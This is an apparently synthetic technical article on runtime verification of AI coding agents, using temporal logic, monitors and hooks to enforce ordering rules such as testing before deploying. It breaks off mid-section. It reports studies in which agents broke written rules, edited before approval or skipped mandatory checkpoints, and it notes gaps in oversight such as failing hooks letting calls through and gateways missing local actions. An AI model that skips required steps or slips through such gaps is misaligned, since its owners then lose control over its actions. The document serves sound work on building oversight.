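# Temporal and history-dependent rules for AI agents, checked by runtime verification

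## Rules about what an agent has already done, and how a monitor checks them

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads the record of what the system has done so far and compares it with a formal rule. Engineers developed the method for conventional software. Since 2025 researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that call tools (such as a file editor, a database or a payment service) in a loop and choose each step themselves.

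Many of the rules people set for agents concern the order of actions. A company might want approval before a purchase, or a login before access to customer records. Whether the agent may take its next step then depends on the steps it took earlier.

### Two runs that end in the same call

Take a coding agent with five tools. *Edit* changes a file, *test* runs the project's tests, *build* compiles the program, *push* uploads the changes to a shared repository, and *deploy* puts the program into live use. Its owners set two rules: "run tests before deploying" and "never push after a failed build". Here are two runs:

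- Run A: edit, test, build, deploy
- Run B: edit, build, deploy

Run A complies with "run tests before deploying" and run B does not, but the deploy call is identical in both, down to the last argument. A stateless rule's verdict depends only on the proposed call, so it must be the same for both runs. The rule therefore either blocks the tested deploy in run A or allows the untested one in run B. A longer list of forbidden commands doesn't help, because the deploy command doesn't show whether the tests ran. The owners need a history-dependent rule, one whose verdict on a call depends on earlier events.

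To check the rule "never push after a failed build", a monitor needs the results of the agent's calls as well as their order. The sequence edit, build, push breaks the rule if the build failed and complies if the build succeeded.

If the tests leave no files behind, runs A and B end with the same code on the same server, so inspecting the outcome afterwards can't tell them apart either. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks on the ground that the final state cannot show whether the agent followed the correct procedure. Their system, *MANTRA*, generates tests of whether agents follow written procedures.

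A team could instead make the deploy tool run only if it finds a fresh test report. This is often a sensible design, but the tool's check is still a history-dependent rule, because the report records an earlier test run.

### The agent's loop and its trace

The language model receives the task and the record of the run so far as text, and it produces a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular arguments. The program around the model runs the tool, appends the result or the error to the text, and hands everything back to the model for the next choice. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, a later system that checks tool calls during a run, write the history $h$ as a list that opens with the task and then alternates between calls and responses:

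$$h = [o_0, \alpha_1, o_1, \alpha_2, o_2, \ldots]$$

Here $o_0$ is the task, $\alpha_i$ is the $i$-th tool call and $o_i$ is what the environment returned after that call. The agent is a function $\pi$ that maps any such history $h$ to a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ over possible next calls. The next call is drawn at random from this distribution, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can make different calls. This is the main difference from a conventional release script, where a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

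A monitor works on events. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) defines an event as any observation about a system, and a trace as a finite sequence of events. For the coding agent, the events might be "test requested", "test returned: all passed" and "user approved the deploy". The choice of events limits which rules a monitor can check. If the log records every test and build only as "shell command ran", no monitor can apply either of the two rules.

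Too much detail in a log can also make a monitor report a violation when nothing went wrong. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a rule that a traffic light's green phase must come directly before red. A trace that records "pedestrian button pressed" between the two phases breaks this rule, even though the light changed correctly. Similarly, a rule that requires a test *immediately* before a deploy is broken if the log records the agent reading a file between them.

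### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

The easiest way to impose an ordering rule is to put it in the prompt or in a file of project instructions that the agent loads at the start. The rule then becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next call. In the notation above, it changes $h$, and through $h$ it changes the probabilities. An untested deploy may become very unlikely, but it remains possible because nothing in the loop checks the call against the rule before the tool runs.

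Coding agents do break written rules often. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 small checking programs, and applied them to four models on 500 coding tasks. The agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied. About half of the violations (50.3%) occurred before the agent packaged its final commit, for instance in how it ran the tests, and only the record of the run reveals those. Part of the problem was simply that agents didn't read the guidelines: given their location and told to look, they searched in only 28.9% of runs. Putting the rules in a local file, with an instruction to read it, improved compliance by 8.75% on average, which still left roughly a third of the applicable rules broken. (Stronger models than these four exist by now and may well do better.)

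Most of those rules concern style and documentation, though. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation built on reviews of coding agents' runs, gives a more direct count of ordering failures. At least 15 of 32 reviews reported skipped or merged steps, edits or tests before approval, or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. In one case, the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. The sample is small and the figure counts reviews that mention such a failure, so it doesn't give the rate at which agents break ordering instructions, but it does show that agents can't be relied on to follow them.

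Repeating an instruction may not fix this. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared project instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The instructions in the second group seem to have no effect on the agent.

### Where a check can sit outside the model

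To stop a tool call, a check has to run after the model has produced the call and before the tool runs. The check can be placed in a hook, which is code that the program around the model runs at fixed moments. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for its coding agent Claude Code lists one event before a tool call, one after a call succeeds and one after a call fails. Before the call, the hook receives the session's identifier, the working directory, the tool's name, its full arguments and the path to the transcript. It can allow the call, deny it, ask the user to confirm it or, in some settings, defer it. It can also rewrite the arguments. After the call, a hook can read the outcome.

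Enforcing the rule "never push after a failed build" takes two hooks. One runs after each build and writes "build failed" to a record if the build fails. The other runs before each push, reads the record, and denies the call if it finds that entry. Keeping a separate record is safer than relying on the transcript file, which Anthropic warns may lag behind the conversation.

A hook that crashes usually lets the call go ahead. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a practitioners' guide that also covers the coding agents Cursor and Codex, therefore concludes that hooks are not really suitable for mandatory policies. This is a fair warning about the default behavior, but it seems too strong for Claude Code, where an administrator can configure a hook to block the action if the hook fails.

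The other common place for a monitor is a gateway, a separate server that requests pass through on their way to the tools. A gateway can serve many agents at once and can run on a machine that the agents cannot change. However, it misses any activity that doesn't pass through it. Agentic Software Engineering used to recommend gateways between a coding agent and its language model, but stopped because so much of the activity, such as edits to local files, happens inside the agent's own environment. A gateway in front of the tools has a similar gap. In the running example, push and deploy contact remote services and would pass through the gateway, while test and build may run entirely on the developer's machine. The gateway would then receive a deploy request with no evidence about the tests.

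### What runtime verification adds to testing, model checking and model judges

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2009) defines runtime verification as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. It describes a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A rule $\varphi$ defines a set of acceptable traces $[\![\varphi]\!]$, and the monitor checks whether the observed trace $w$ belongs to that set. The correct verdict is often "undecided", because the run isn't over and could still satisfy or violate the rule.

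For "run tests before deploying", on the loosest reading, where any earlier test counts, one bit of memory is enough:

1. The monitor starts in the state "untested".
2. When a test returns, it moves to "tested" and stays there.
3. When a deploy call arrives, it reports a violation if the state is still "untested".

Edits, builds and pushes do not change the monitor's state. The monitor never has to reread the trace, so the check takes the same amount of computation at step 5,000 of a run as at step 5.

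Model checking takes a mathematical model of the system and examines every run the model allows. When it succeeds, it rules out violations in advance, which no monitor can do. But the number of states to explore is often huge, and somebody must supply the model. Checking one run is also formally easier. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two tasks for nondeterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject sequences. Deciding whether a machine accepts a given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, while deciding whether one machine accepts every sequence that another accepts is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be far harder. A monitor can also work on a black box, with no description of its inside, which matters for language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of a whole system as currently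 impractical when the system contains a large language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement to it. However, a monitor checks only the runs it observes, so finding no violations in a thousand runs doesn't prove that the next run will have none.

Testing also examines single runs, but on inputs that somebody chose beforehand, and usually before release. A monitor takes whatever inputs real use brings. Leucker and Schallhart call monitors that stay in the finished product "testing forever". (The coding agent's *test* tool is a different matter: it checks the program the agent is writing, and the monitor checks the agent.)

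The newest alternative is to give a second language model, the judge, the rule and the trace and ask whether the agent broke the rule. The rule doesn't have to be formalized, and the judge can interpret free text, such as whether a user's "fine, go on" amounted to approval. Claude Code's hooks support this directly, so a hook doesn't necessarily run a formal monitor. However, a judge can return different verdicts on the same trace, and Anand and colleagues write in *MANTRA* that judges struggle with strict temporal constraints over long traces.

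There is still little evidence from direct comparisons. In the experiments on MENTOR, Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On one set of office procedures, an agent using the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 51% with no guard, 62% with AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules by program, and 28% with DynaGuard, a language model specialised in judging compliance. On a set of retail procedures, the agent scored 16% with no guard and 19% with either guard. These scores depend on both the accuracy of the verdicts and the agent's reaction to a refusal. Agents without advice on what to do next tended to repeat the blocked call. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the judges themselves.

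MENTOR combines the two approaches. A language model assigns fixed labels, such as "distance of 500 km or more", to free-text tool outputs, and an ordinary program then applies the ordering rules to the labels. The model can still mislabel an output, but it no longer has to track the order of events.

### Reporting a violation and preventing one

A monitor by itself only reports a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to detection and treat any intervention as a further step built on it. The same monitor can run offline, over stored logs, or online, beside the agent. Offline, it would find the untested deploy in run B after the deploy had happened. Online, it runs in a hook before the tool call and checks the trace of run B with the proposed deploy added, so the surrounding program can refuse to run the tool. This refusal is runtime enforcement, which uses a monitor's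 verdict to block, replace or add actions so that the run obeys the rule.

Authors use the terms "monitoring" and "verification" differently. Bartocci and colleagues note that some take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to be passive. A product that claims to "monitor" agents therefore may or may not be able to stop their actions.

### From program logic to agents

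In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about programs. Temporal logic has operators for order in time, such as "always" and "eventually". Much of its early use was in proofs and model checking. Around 2000, researchers began to generate monitors from temporal formulas. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, built a tool that checked Java programs by analysing single runs. The field takes its name, runtime verification, from a 2001 workshop that became a yearly conference in 2010.

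*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) is one of the early applications of runtime verification to language-model agents. It used hooks in Google's Agent Development Kit to monitor a demonstration system in which three agents handled greetings, weather questions and farewells. One rule required every transfer to the greeting agent to be followed immediately by a call to its "say hello" tool and then by a transfer back. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, ten runs produced no violations. With a small Llama 3.2 model in two of the roles, some of ten runs broke the expected order, and the monitor flagged them. This was a toy system, and ten clean runs can't rule out rare failures by the stronger model, but the monitor did work with an agent framework that developers already use.

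The defences that ship with agents still mostly check single calls or prompts, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies published since 2022. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Their main search ended in May 2026, before MENTOR, which checks each proposed call against the history of the run, appeared that October.

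## Stating an ordering rule exactly

A monitor can apply a rule only if the rule determines, for every possible trace, whether the agent complied. "Run tests before deploying" doesn't, because it leaves open whether the tests have to pass, whether a pass still counts after the agent changes the code, and whether one pass covers two deploys. Each answer corresponds to a different formula in temporal logic, so anyone who writes the rule as a formula has to answer these questions.

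### Operators for the future and the past

The formulas describe a finite trace $w$ with positions $1, 2, \ldots, n$, one for each event. At each position, every atomic proposition, such as *edit* or *test_pass*, is either true or false. The connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\to$ (if ... then) combine facts about one position, while temporal operators refer to other positions.

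*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite traces, whose operators look forward. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) describes a counterpart, pure-past LTL, whose operators look backward. The table explains both kinds of operator on the four-event trace *edit, test_pass, edit, deploy*.

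| Operator | True at position $i$ if | Example on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ (next) | position $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there | $\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 1 |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ or later | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 1 and 2 |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ and at every later position | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 3 and 4 |
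| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ is true at $i$ or later, and $\varphi$ is true from $i$ up to just before then | $\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 1 and 2 |
| $\mathsf{Y}\,\varphi$ (previously) | position $i-1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there | $\mathsf{Y}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 3 |
| $\mathsf{O}\,\varphi$ (once) | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ or earlier | $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 2, 3 and 4 |
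| $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ (since) | $\psi$ is true at $i$ or earlier, and $\varphi$ is true at every position after that, up to and including $i$ | $\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ is true at 2 |

"Until" and "since" are the easiest to get wrong, so their formal definitions are worth having. Write $w,i \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at position $i$ of $w$". Then:

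$$w,i \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \iff \exists j,\ i \le j \le n:\ w,j \models \psi \ \text{ and }\ w,k \models \varphi \text{ for all } i \le k < j$$

$$w,i \models \varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi \iff \exists j,\ 1 \le j \le i:\ w,j \models \psi \ \text{ and }\ w,k \models \varphi \text{ for all } j < k \le i$$

Experts make mistakes here too. De Giacomo and Vardi swap the two operands of "until" in their paper's informal English explanation, although the formal definition that follows is correct.

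"Until" requires $\psi$ to happen at some point. The weak version, $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$, is also true if $\psi$ never happens and $\varphi$ stays true to the end.

A trace satisfies a future formula if the formula is true at position 1, and a pure-past formula if it is true at the last position. The rules below put $\mathsf{G}$ in front of a past formula, so that formula must be true at every position. A monitor can check such a rule as each event arrives, because the past formula never depends on what the agent does next.

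On a finite trace, $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ is false at the last position whatever $\varphi$ is, so the rule $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{edit} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{test})$ fails on any run that ends with an edit. The weak next operator $\mathsf{N}\,\varphi$ is true there. *DeepDFA* (2026), a method for adding temporal rules to neural networks, defines it as $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\neg\varphi$. Some formulas also mean different things on finite and infinite traces. $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ means on an infinite trace that tests pass again and again forever, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the last event is a passing test.

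The meaning of "next" and "previously" also depends on what counts as a position. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks agents' tool calls against LTLf rules. ContrAgent records each agent action and the tool's result at a single position, so $\mathsf{X}$ refers to the agent's next action. If results had their own positions, $\mathsf{X}$ would often refer to the result of the current call.

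### What the two example rules could mean

The loosest useful reading of "run tests before deploying" is that some test has passed at some time before each deploy:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass})$$

This already goes beyond the English, which asks only that the agent run the tests. It is still weak. An agent could pass the tests once in the morning, rewrite half the program and deploy in the afternoon. To prevent that, the rule has to require that no edit has followed the last passing test:

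$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to (\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}))$$

This formula still allows a deploy after the tests pass and then fail on a rerun with no edit in between, perhaps because one of them is unreliable. It checks only that no edit has occurred since the pass. Owners who want the latest result to count can replace $\neg\mathit{edit}$ with $(\neg\mathit{edit} \wedge \neg\mathit{test\_fail})$. They may also want a separate test run for each deploy, which none of these formulas requires. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \mathsf{Y}(\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}))$ does, because a pass that came before one deploy cannot count for the next.

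"Never push after a failed build" is ambiguous in a different way. Read literally, it forbids pushing for the rest of the run once any build has failed:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{push} \to \neg\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{build\_fail})$$

More plausibly, the ban ends when a build succeeds:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{push} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{build\_ok}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{build\_fail}))$$

The part in the inner brackets is true if a build has failed and none has succeeded since. On the trace *build_fail, edit, build_ok, push*, the first formula forbids the push and the second permits it. The first formula is the closer translation of the word "never", but hardly anyone would want it, because one typing error that breaks a build would stop a coding agent from ever delivering its work.

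Neither formula requires a build. An agent that edits a file and pushes it straight away complies with both, because no build has failed. If the owners meant that every push needs a successful build of the current code, the formula should be $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{push} \to (\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{build\_ok}))$, which has the same form as the stricter test rule. The owners have to decide which rule they meant, but writing the candidates in logic lets them try each one on a few short traces before an agent runs under it.

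### Updating the verdict one event at a time

The one-bit monitor for the loosest test rule is a special case of a general method, which computes the value of each past operator from the current event and the operator's value one event earlier.

For "once", this is immediate. Some position up to $i$ satisfies $p$ if position $i$ does, or if some position up to $i-1$ does. For "since", there are two cases to consider. If $q$ is true now, then $p\,\mathsf{S}\,q$ is true, because no later position exists at which $p$ could fail. If $q$ was last true earlier, then $p$ has to be true now and $p\,\mathsf{S}\,q$ has to have been true at the previous position. Writing $[\varphi]_i$ for the truth value of $\varphi$ at position $i$:

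$$[\mathsf{O}\,p]_i = [p]_i \vee [\mathsf{O}\,p]_{i-1}$$

$$[p\,\mathsf{S}\,q]_i = [q]_i \vee ([p]_i \wedge [p\,\mathsf{S}\,q]_{i-1})$$

Both values start as false before the first event. Here are the two test rules on the trace *edit, test_pass, edit, deploy*, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Position | Event | $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ | $\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
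|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | 0 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 2 | test_pass | 1 | 1 | holds | holds |
| 3 | edit | 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 4 | deploy | 1 | 0 | allows the deploy | refuses the deploy |

At position 3, the edit makes $\neg\mathit{edit}$ false and no test passes, so the "since" value drops to 0. At position 4, $\neg\mathit{edit}$ is true again, but the stored value is 0, and only a new passing test can raise it. The "once" value stays at 1 for the rest of the run.

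*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) uses these equations to generate a small monitoring program for each past formula. The program keeps two arrays, *pre* for the previous event and *now* for the current one, each with one bit per subformula. At each event, it computes the values in *now*, starting with the smallest subformulas and ending with the whole formula. It reports a violation if the whole formula's value is 0, then copies *now* into *pre*.

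The formula inside the $\mathsf{G}$ of the stricter test rule has six subformulas: *edit*, *test_pass*, *deploy*, $\neg\mathit{edit}$, the "since" formula and the whole implication. The monitor therefore needs twelve bits, however long the run. A hand-written monitor could store just one bit between events, the value of the "since" formula, because it can recompute the other five values at each event.

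Aminof and colleagues make $\mathsf{Y}\,\varphi$ false at the first position, because nothing came before. Havelund and Roşu give it the same value as $\varphi$ there, assuming the program was already in its current state when monitoring began. That is a sensible guess for a lasting condition such as "the gate is up", but a poor one for an event. Under their convention, a monitor for the rule "never push twice in a row", $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{push} \to \neg\mathsf{Y}\,\mathit{push})$, would report a violation if the first event in the trace was a push. Tool calls are events, so monitors of them should normally treat $\mathsf{Y}\,\varphi$ as false at the first position.

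Havelund and Roşu also recommend giving people who write rules many operators, rather than only the two or three from which logicians like to define everything. They prove that twelve such minimal sets have equal power. The larger set they recommend includes an interval operator $[p, q)$, which means that $p$ has happened and $q$ hasn't happened since. With it, the stricter test rule becomes $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to [\mathit{test\_pass}, \mathit{edit}))$, which is probably easier to read than the version with "since".

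### The stricter test rule as a state machine

The same rule can take the form of a finite automaton with three states:

```
                 test_pass
            ------------------>
start --> STALE              FRESH
            <------------------
              |     edit
              |
              | deploy
              v
           VIOLATED
```

The machine starts in STALE, meaning that no test has passed since the last edit, or that none has passed at all. A passing test moves it to FRESH, and an edit moves it back. A deploy in FRESH changes nothing. A deploy in STALE moves the machine to VIOLATED, where it stays permanently. Events not shown in the diagram don't change the state. FRESH and STALE are the two values of the "since" bit in the table above, and VIOLATED records that the agent has broken the rule.

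For a rule this small, many engineers will find the diagram clearer than the formula. Formulas are more convenient when several rules apply at once, because engineers can write and change each one separately. A single state machine for all the rules has to track every combination of their states.

### From formula to automaton

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, one with exactly one next state for each state and event. The automaton accepts the traces that satisfy the formula and no others. A method known as formula progression builds it by rewriting the formula after each event into a condition on the rest of the run. The main rewriting rules, for an event $e$, are:

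$$\mathrm{prog}(\mathsf{G}\,\varphi, e) = \mathrm{prog}(\varphi, e) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\varphi$$

$$\mathrm{prog}(\mathsf{F}\,\varphi, e) = \mathrm{prog}(\varphi, e) \vee \mathsf{F}\,\varphi$$

$$\mathrm{prog}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi, e) = \mathrm{prog}(\psi, e) \vee (\mathrm{prog}(\varphi, e) \wedge \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)$$

An atomic proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on the event. Take the rule that a passing test must follow every edit, $\rho = \mathsf{G}(\mathit{edit} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass})$:

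1. Before any event, the condition on the run is $\rho$ itself.
2. After an edit, it is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass} \wedge \rho$: the agent now owes a passing test, and the rule continues to apply.
3. A second edit leaves this condition unchanged, because one passing test will satisfy both edits.
4. A passing test removes the debt and restores $\rho$.

No other condition ever arises, so the automaton has two states. It accepts a run that ends in the first and rejects a run that ends in the second. (What a monitor should report in the second state while the agent is still working is a question for the next section.)

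The process always ends with finitely many states because, as *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) explains, progression only combines existing temporal subformulas with "and", "or" and "not". However, $k$ subformulas can combine in up to $2^{2^k}$ logically different ways, which is 16 for two subformulas and more than four billion for five. This double exponential is the true worst case for LTLf, although *DeepDFA* describes the automata as often small in practice. The rule about edits and tests has two temporal subformulas and uses two of the 16 possible states.

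Past formulas have a much better worst case. A monitor with $k$ stored bits has at most $2^k$ states, so the automaton's size is at most singly exponential in $k$, with no more than 32 states for five bits. The automaton often doesn't need to be listed state by state, since the update equations already describe it compactly. Aminof and colleagues note that a program can produce this compact description in time proportional to the length of the formula.

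In principle the two logics can express the same rules, but translating a formula from one to the other can make it exponentially longer, so the choice matters when a rule is complicated. The past logic suits rules of the form "B only if A came first", which include most rules that restrict an agent's next call. The future logic suits rules of the form "after A, the agent must still do B".

Monitors for future formulas can also avoid building the whole automaton. ContrAgent keeps only the current condition for each rule and rewrites it at each event. Xiao and colleagues note that this can delay reports of permanent violations. ContrAgent reports one when the condition simplifies to "false", but its simplifier may not immediately detect that a complicated condition has become impossible to satisfy. The reports it does make are always correct.

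### Patterns that LTLf cannot express

Some finite automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. Suppose a tool called *toggle* flips a server's maintenance mode between on and off. The mode is initially off, and a rule permits database migrations only while it is on. The monitor has to track whether the number of toggles so far is odd. An automaton can do this with two states, but no LTLf formula can distinguish odd from even when the number has no upper limit. *Incorporating Monitors in Reactive Synthesis without Paying the Price* (2021) gives a simpler example from ordinary LTL, which cannot require $p$ at every even step while leaving the odd steps free.

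De Giacomo and Vardi give the exact boundary. LTLf expresses the same sets of traces as star-free regular expressions, which allow choice, sequence and complement ("anything except") but no unrestricted repetition. Their examples of what this excludes are traces of even length, and traces in which two conditions alternate from beginning to end. The second example needs some care, because it depends on both conditions being able to hold at the same position. If *edit* and *test* never coincide, LTLf can require strict alternation:

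$$\mathit{edit} \wedge \mathsf{G}(\mathit{edit} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{test}) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\mathit{test} \to \mathsf{N}\,\mathit{edit})$$

For rules that lie beyond the boundary, De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf. It adds formulas such as $\langle r \rangle \varphi$, which means that some stretch of the trace, starting from the current position, matches the regular expression $r$ and ends where $\varphi$ is true. LDLf can express everything that a finite automaton can. Deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf.

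This limit probably won't affect many people who write rules for agents. In the maintenance example, the problem goes away if each toggle records the resulting mode as *maint_on* or *maint_off*. The rule then becomes $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{migrate} \to (\neg\mathit{maint\_off}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{maint\_on}))$. Rules about particular files or customers, deadlines, and running totals are far more common, and they need different extensions.

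### Catalogues of ready-made patterns

Few people can write a correct temporal formula from scratch. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, illustrated the difficulty with a lift. The requirement was that, between a call from a floor and the opening of the doors there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL this takes five nested "until" operators. Their remedy was a catalogue of common patterns, each with a formula into which the user inserts the relevant events. The companion website, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, lists the formulas. Four of them matter most for agents:

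| Pattern | Formula | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of $P$ | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg P$ | never delete the production database |
| Precedence: $S$ before $P$ | $\neg P\,\mathsf{W}\,S$ | no purchase before approval |
| Response: $S$ after $P$ | $\mathsf{G}(P \to \mathsf{F}\,S)$ | after every deploy, notify the team |
| Bounded existence: $P$ at most twice | $\neg P\,\mathsf{W}\,(P\,\mathsf{W}\,(\neg P\,\mathsf{W}\,(P\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg P)))$ | at most two deploys |

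The precedence formula is the looser test rule in another notation: $\neg\mathit{deploy}\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$ accepts exactly the same traces as $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass})$.

The formula for bounded existence is a trap for anyone who monitors tool calls. It counts how often $P$ *becomes* true, which is right for a lasting condition such as "the lift is at this floor". In a log of events, three deploys in a row form one unbroken stretch in which *deploy* is true, so the formula counts them as one and accepts the run. A version with past operators counts each event:

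$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \neg\mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{O}(\mathit{deploy} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{deploy}))$$

This rule forbids a deploy if an earlier deploy had another one before it, which allows at most two deploys. Raising the limit by one adds another nested condition, so a plain counter is better for a limit of fifty.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. Dwyer and colleagues distinguish five: the whole run, before $R$, after $Q$, between $Q$ and $R$, and after $Q$ until $R$. The two readings of the push rule differ only in scope. The literal one is absence of *push* after *build_fail*, and the plausible one is absence of *push* after *build_fail* until *build_ok*:

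$$\mathsf{G}((\mathit{build\_fail} \wedge \neg\mathit{build\_ok}) \to (\neg\mathit{push}\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathit{build\_ok}))$$

The scope "between *build_fail* and *build_ok*" sounds the same, but a "between" scope applies only if its closing event occurs. An agent that breaks the build, pushes and stops without a later successful build would therefore comply, even though the rule should prevent this.

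The stricter test rule combines two entries from the catalogue. A passing test must precede the first deploy, and after each edit, no deploy may occur until a test passes.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether the catalogue covered what people need. The sources included work on hardware, communication protocols, databases and user interfaces. They matched 511 of the specifications (92%) to a pattern. Response was the most common, with 245, followed by universality (something is true throughout) with 119 and absence with 85. About 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run. The researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555, which might have inflated the match, but other people's specifications fitted the patterns even better. About ten of the formal specifications were clearly wrong, because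 they either didn't match their own prose descriptions or made no sense.

Precedence accounted for only 26 of the 555 specifications in the survey. It may well be more common in rules for agents, since so many of them require a check, an approval or a login before some risky step. The survey is good evidence that a short list of patterns can cover most rules, but weaker evidence about which patterns an agent's owners will need most.

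Business software has a similar catalogue in DECLARE, a system for managing workflows such as the steps in treating a patient or handling an insurance claim. Its designers, van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, wanted to give staff more freedom than a fixed flowchart does. *Declarative workflows* (2009) explains that in DECLARE "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden". Each constraint template has a name, a symbol for diagrams and an LTL formula, so users can draw a constraint without writing logic.

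Their main example is a hospital department that treats suspected fractures:

- *Init*: the process starts with an examination. The formula is just $\mathit{examination}$, because a trace has to satisfy it at position 1.
- *Precedence*: surgery, fixation and a cast all require an earlier X-ray, $\neg(\mathit{surgery} \vee \mathit{fixation} \vee \mathit{cast})\,\mathsf{W}\,\mathit{xray}$.
- *1 of 4*: the patient receives at least one of surgery, fixation, a cast or a sling, $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{surgery} \vee \mathit{fixation} \vee \mathit{cast} \vee \mathit{sling})$.
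- *Not co-existence*: the patient never receives both a cast and fixation, $\neg(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{cast} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{fixation})$.
- *Response*: rehabilitation follows surgery, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{surgery} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{rehab})$. This constraint is optional, and the system only advises the specialist to follow it.

Doctors can give medication at any stage and repeat examinations and X-rays, and nobody has to list the resulting paths. The ban on combining a cast and fixation would be hard to express in a flowchart, which would need a fixed moment at which the doctor chooses between them.

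This approach suits agents that choose their own steps. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* reaches the same conclusion from a small weather demonstration. It includes a complete five-state diagram of the permitted behaviour, but argues that a full state machine often specifies too much and that temporal rules can cover the parts that matter. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) name DECLARE as the direct motivation for *AgentLTL*, a rule language for tool-using agents. One of their examples, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{cite})$, applies DECLARE's response template to a research assistant that must follow every search with a citation.

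Separate constraints can contradict one another. Suppose one person requires a test before the first edit, so that the agent knows the starting state, and another requires an edit before the first test, to save computing time. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they permit neither edits nor tests. If a third rule requires at least one edit, no run can satisfy all three. Someone drawing a flowchart would probably notice the conflict, but it is easy to miss in a list of forty constraints. A program can find such conflicts before the agent starts by checking whether any trace satisfies all the formulas at once. ContrAgent checks its rule library this way and reports the smallest groups of rules that no run can satisfy together.

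## Which rules can be enforced while a run is unfinished

Suppose a coding agent has just edited a file and is still working. Its owners require a passing test after every edit:

$$\rho = \mathsf{G}(\mathit{edit} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{test\_pass})$$

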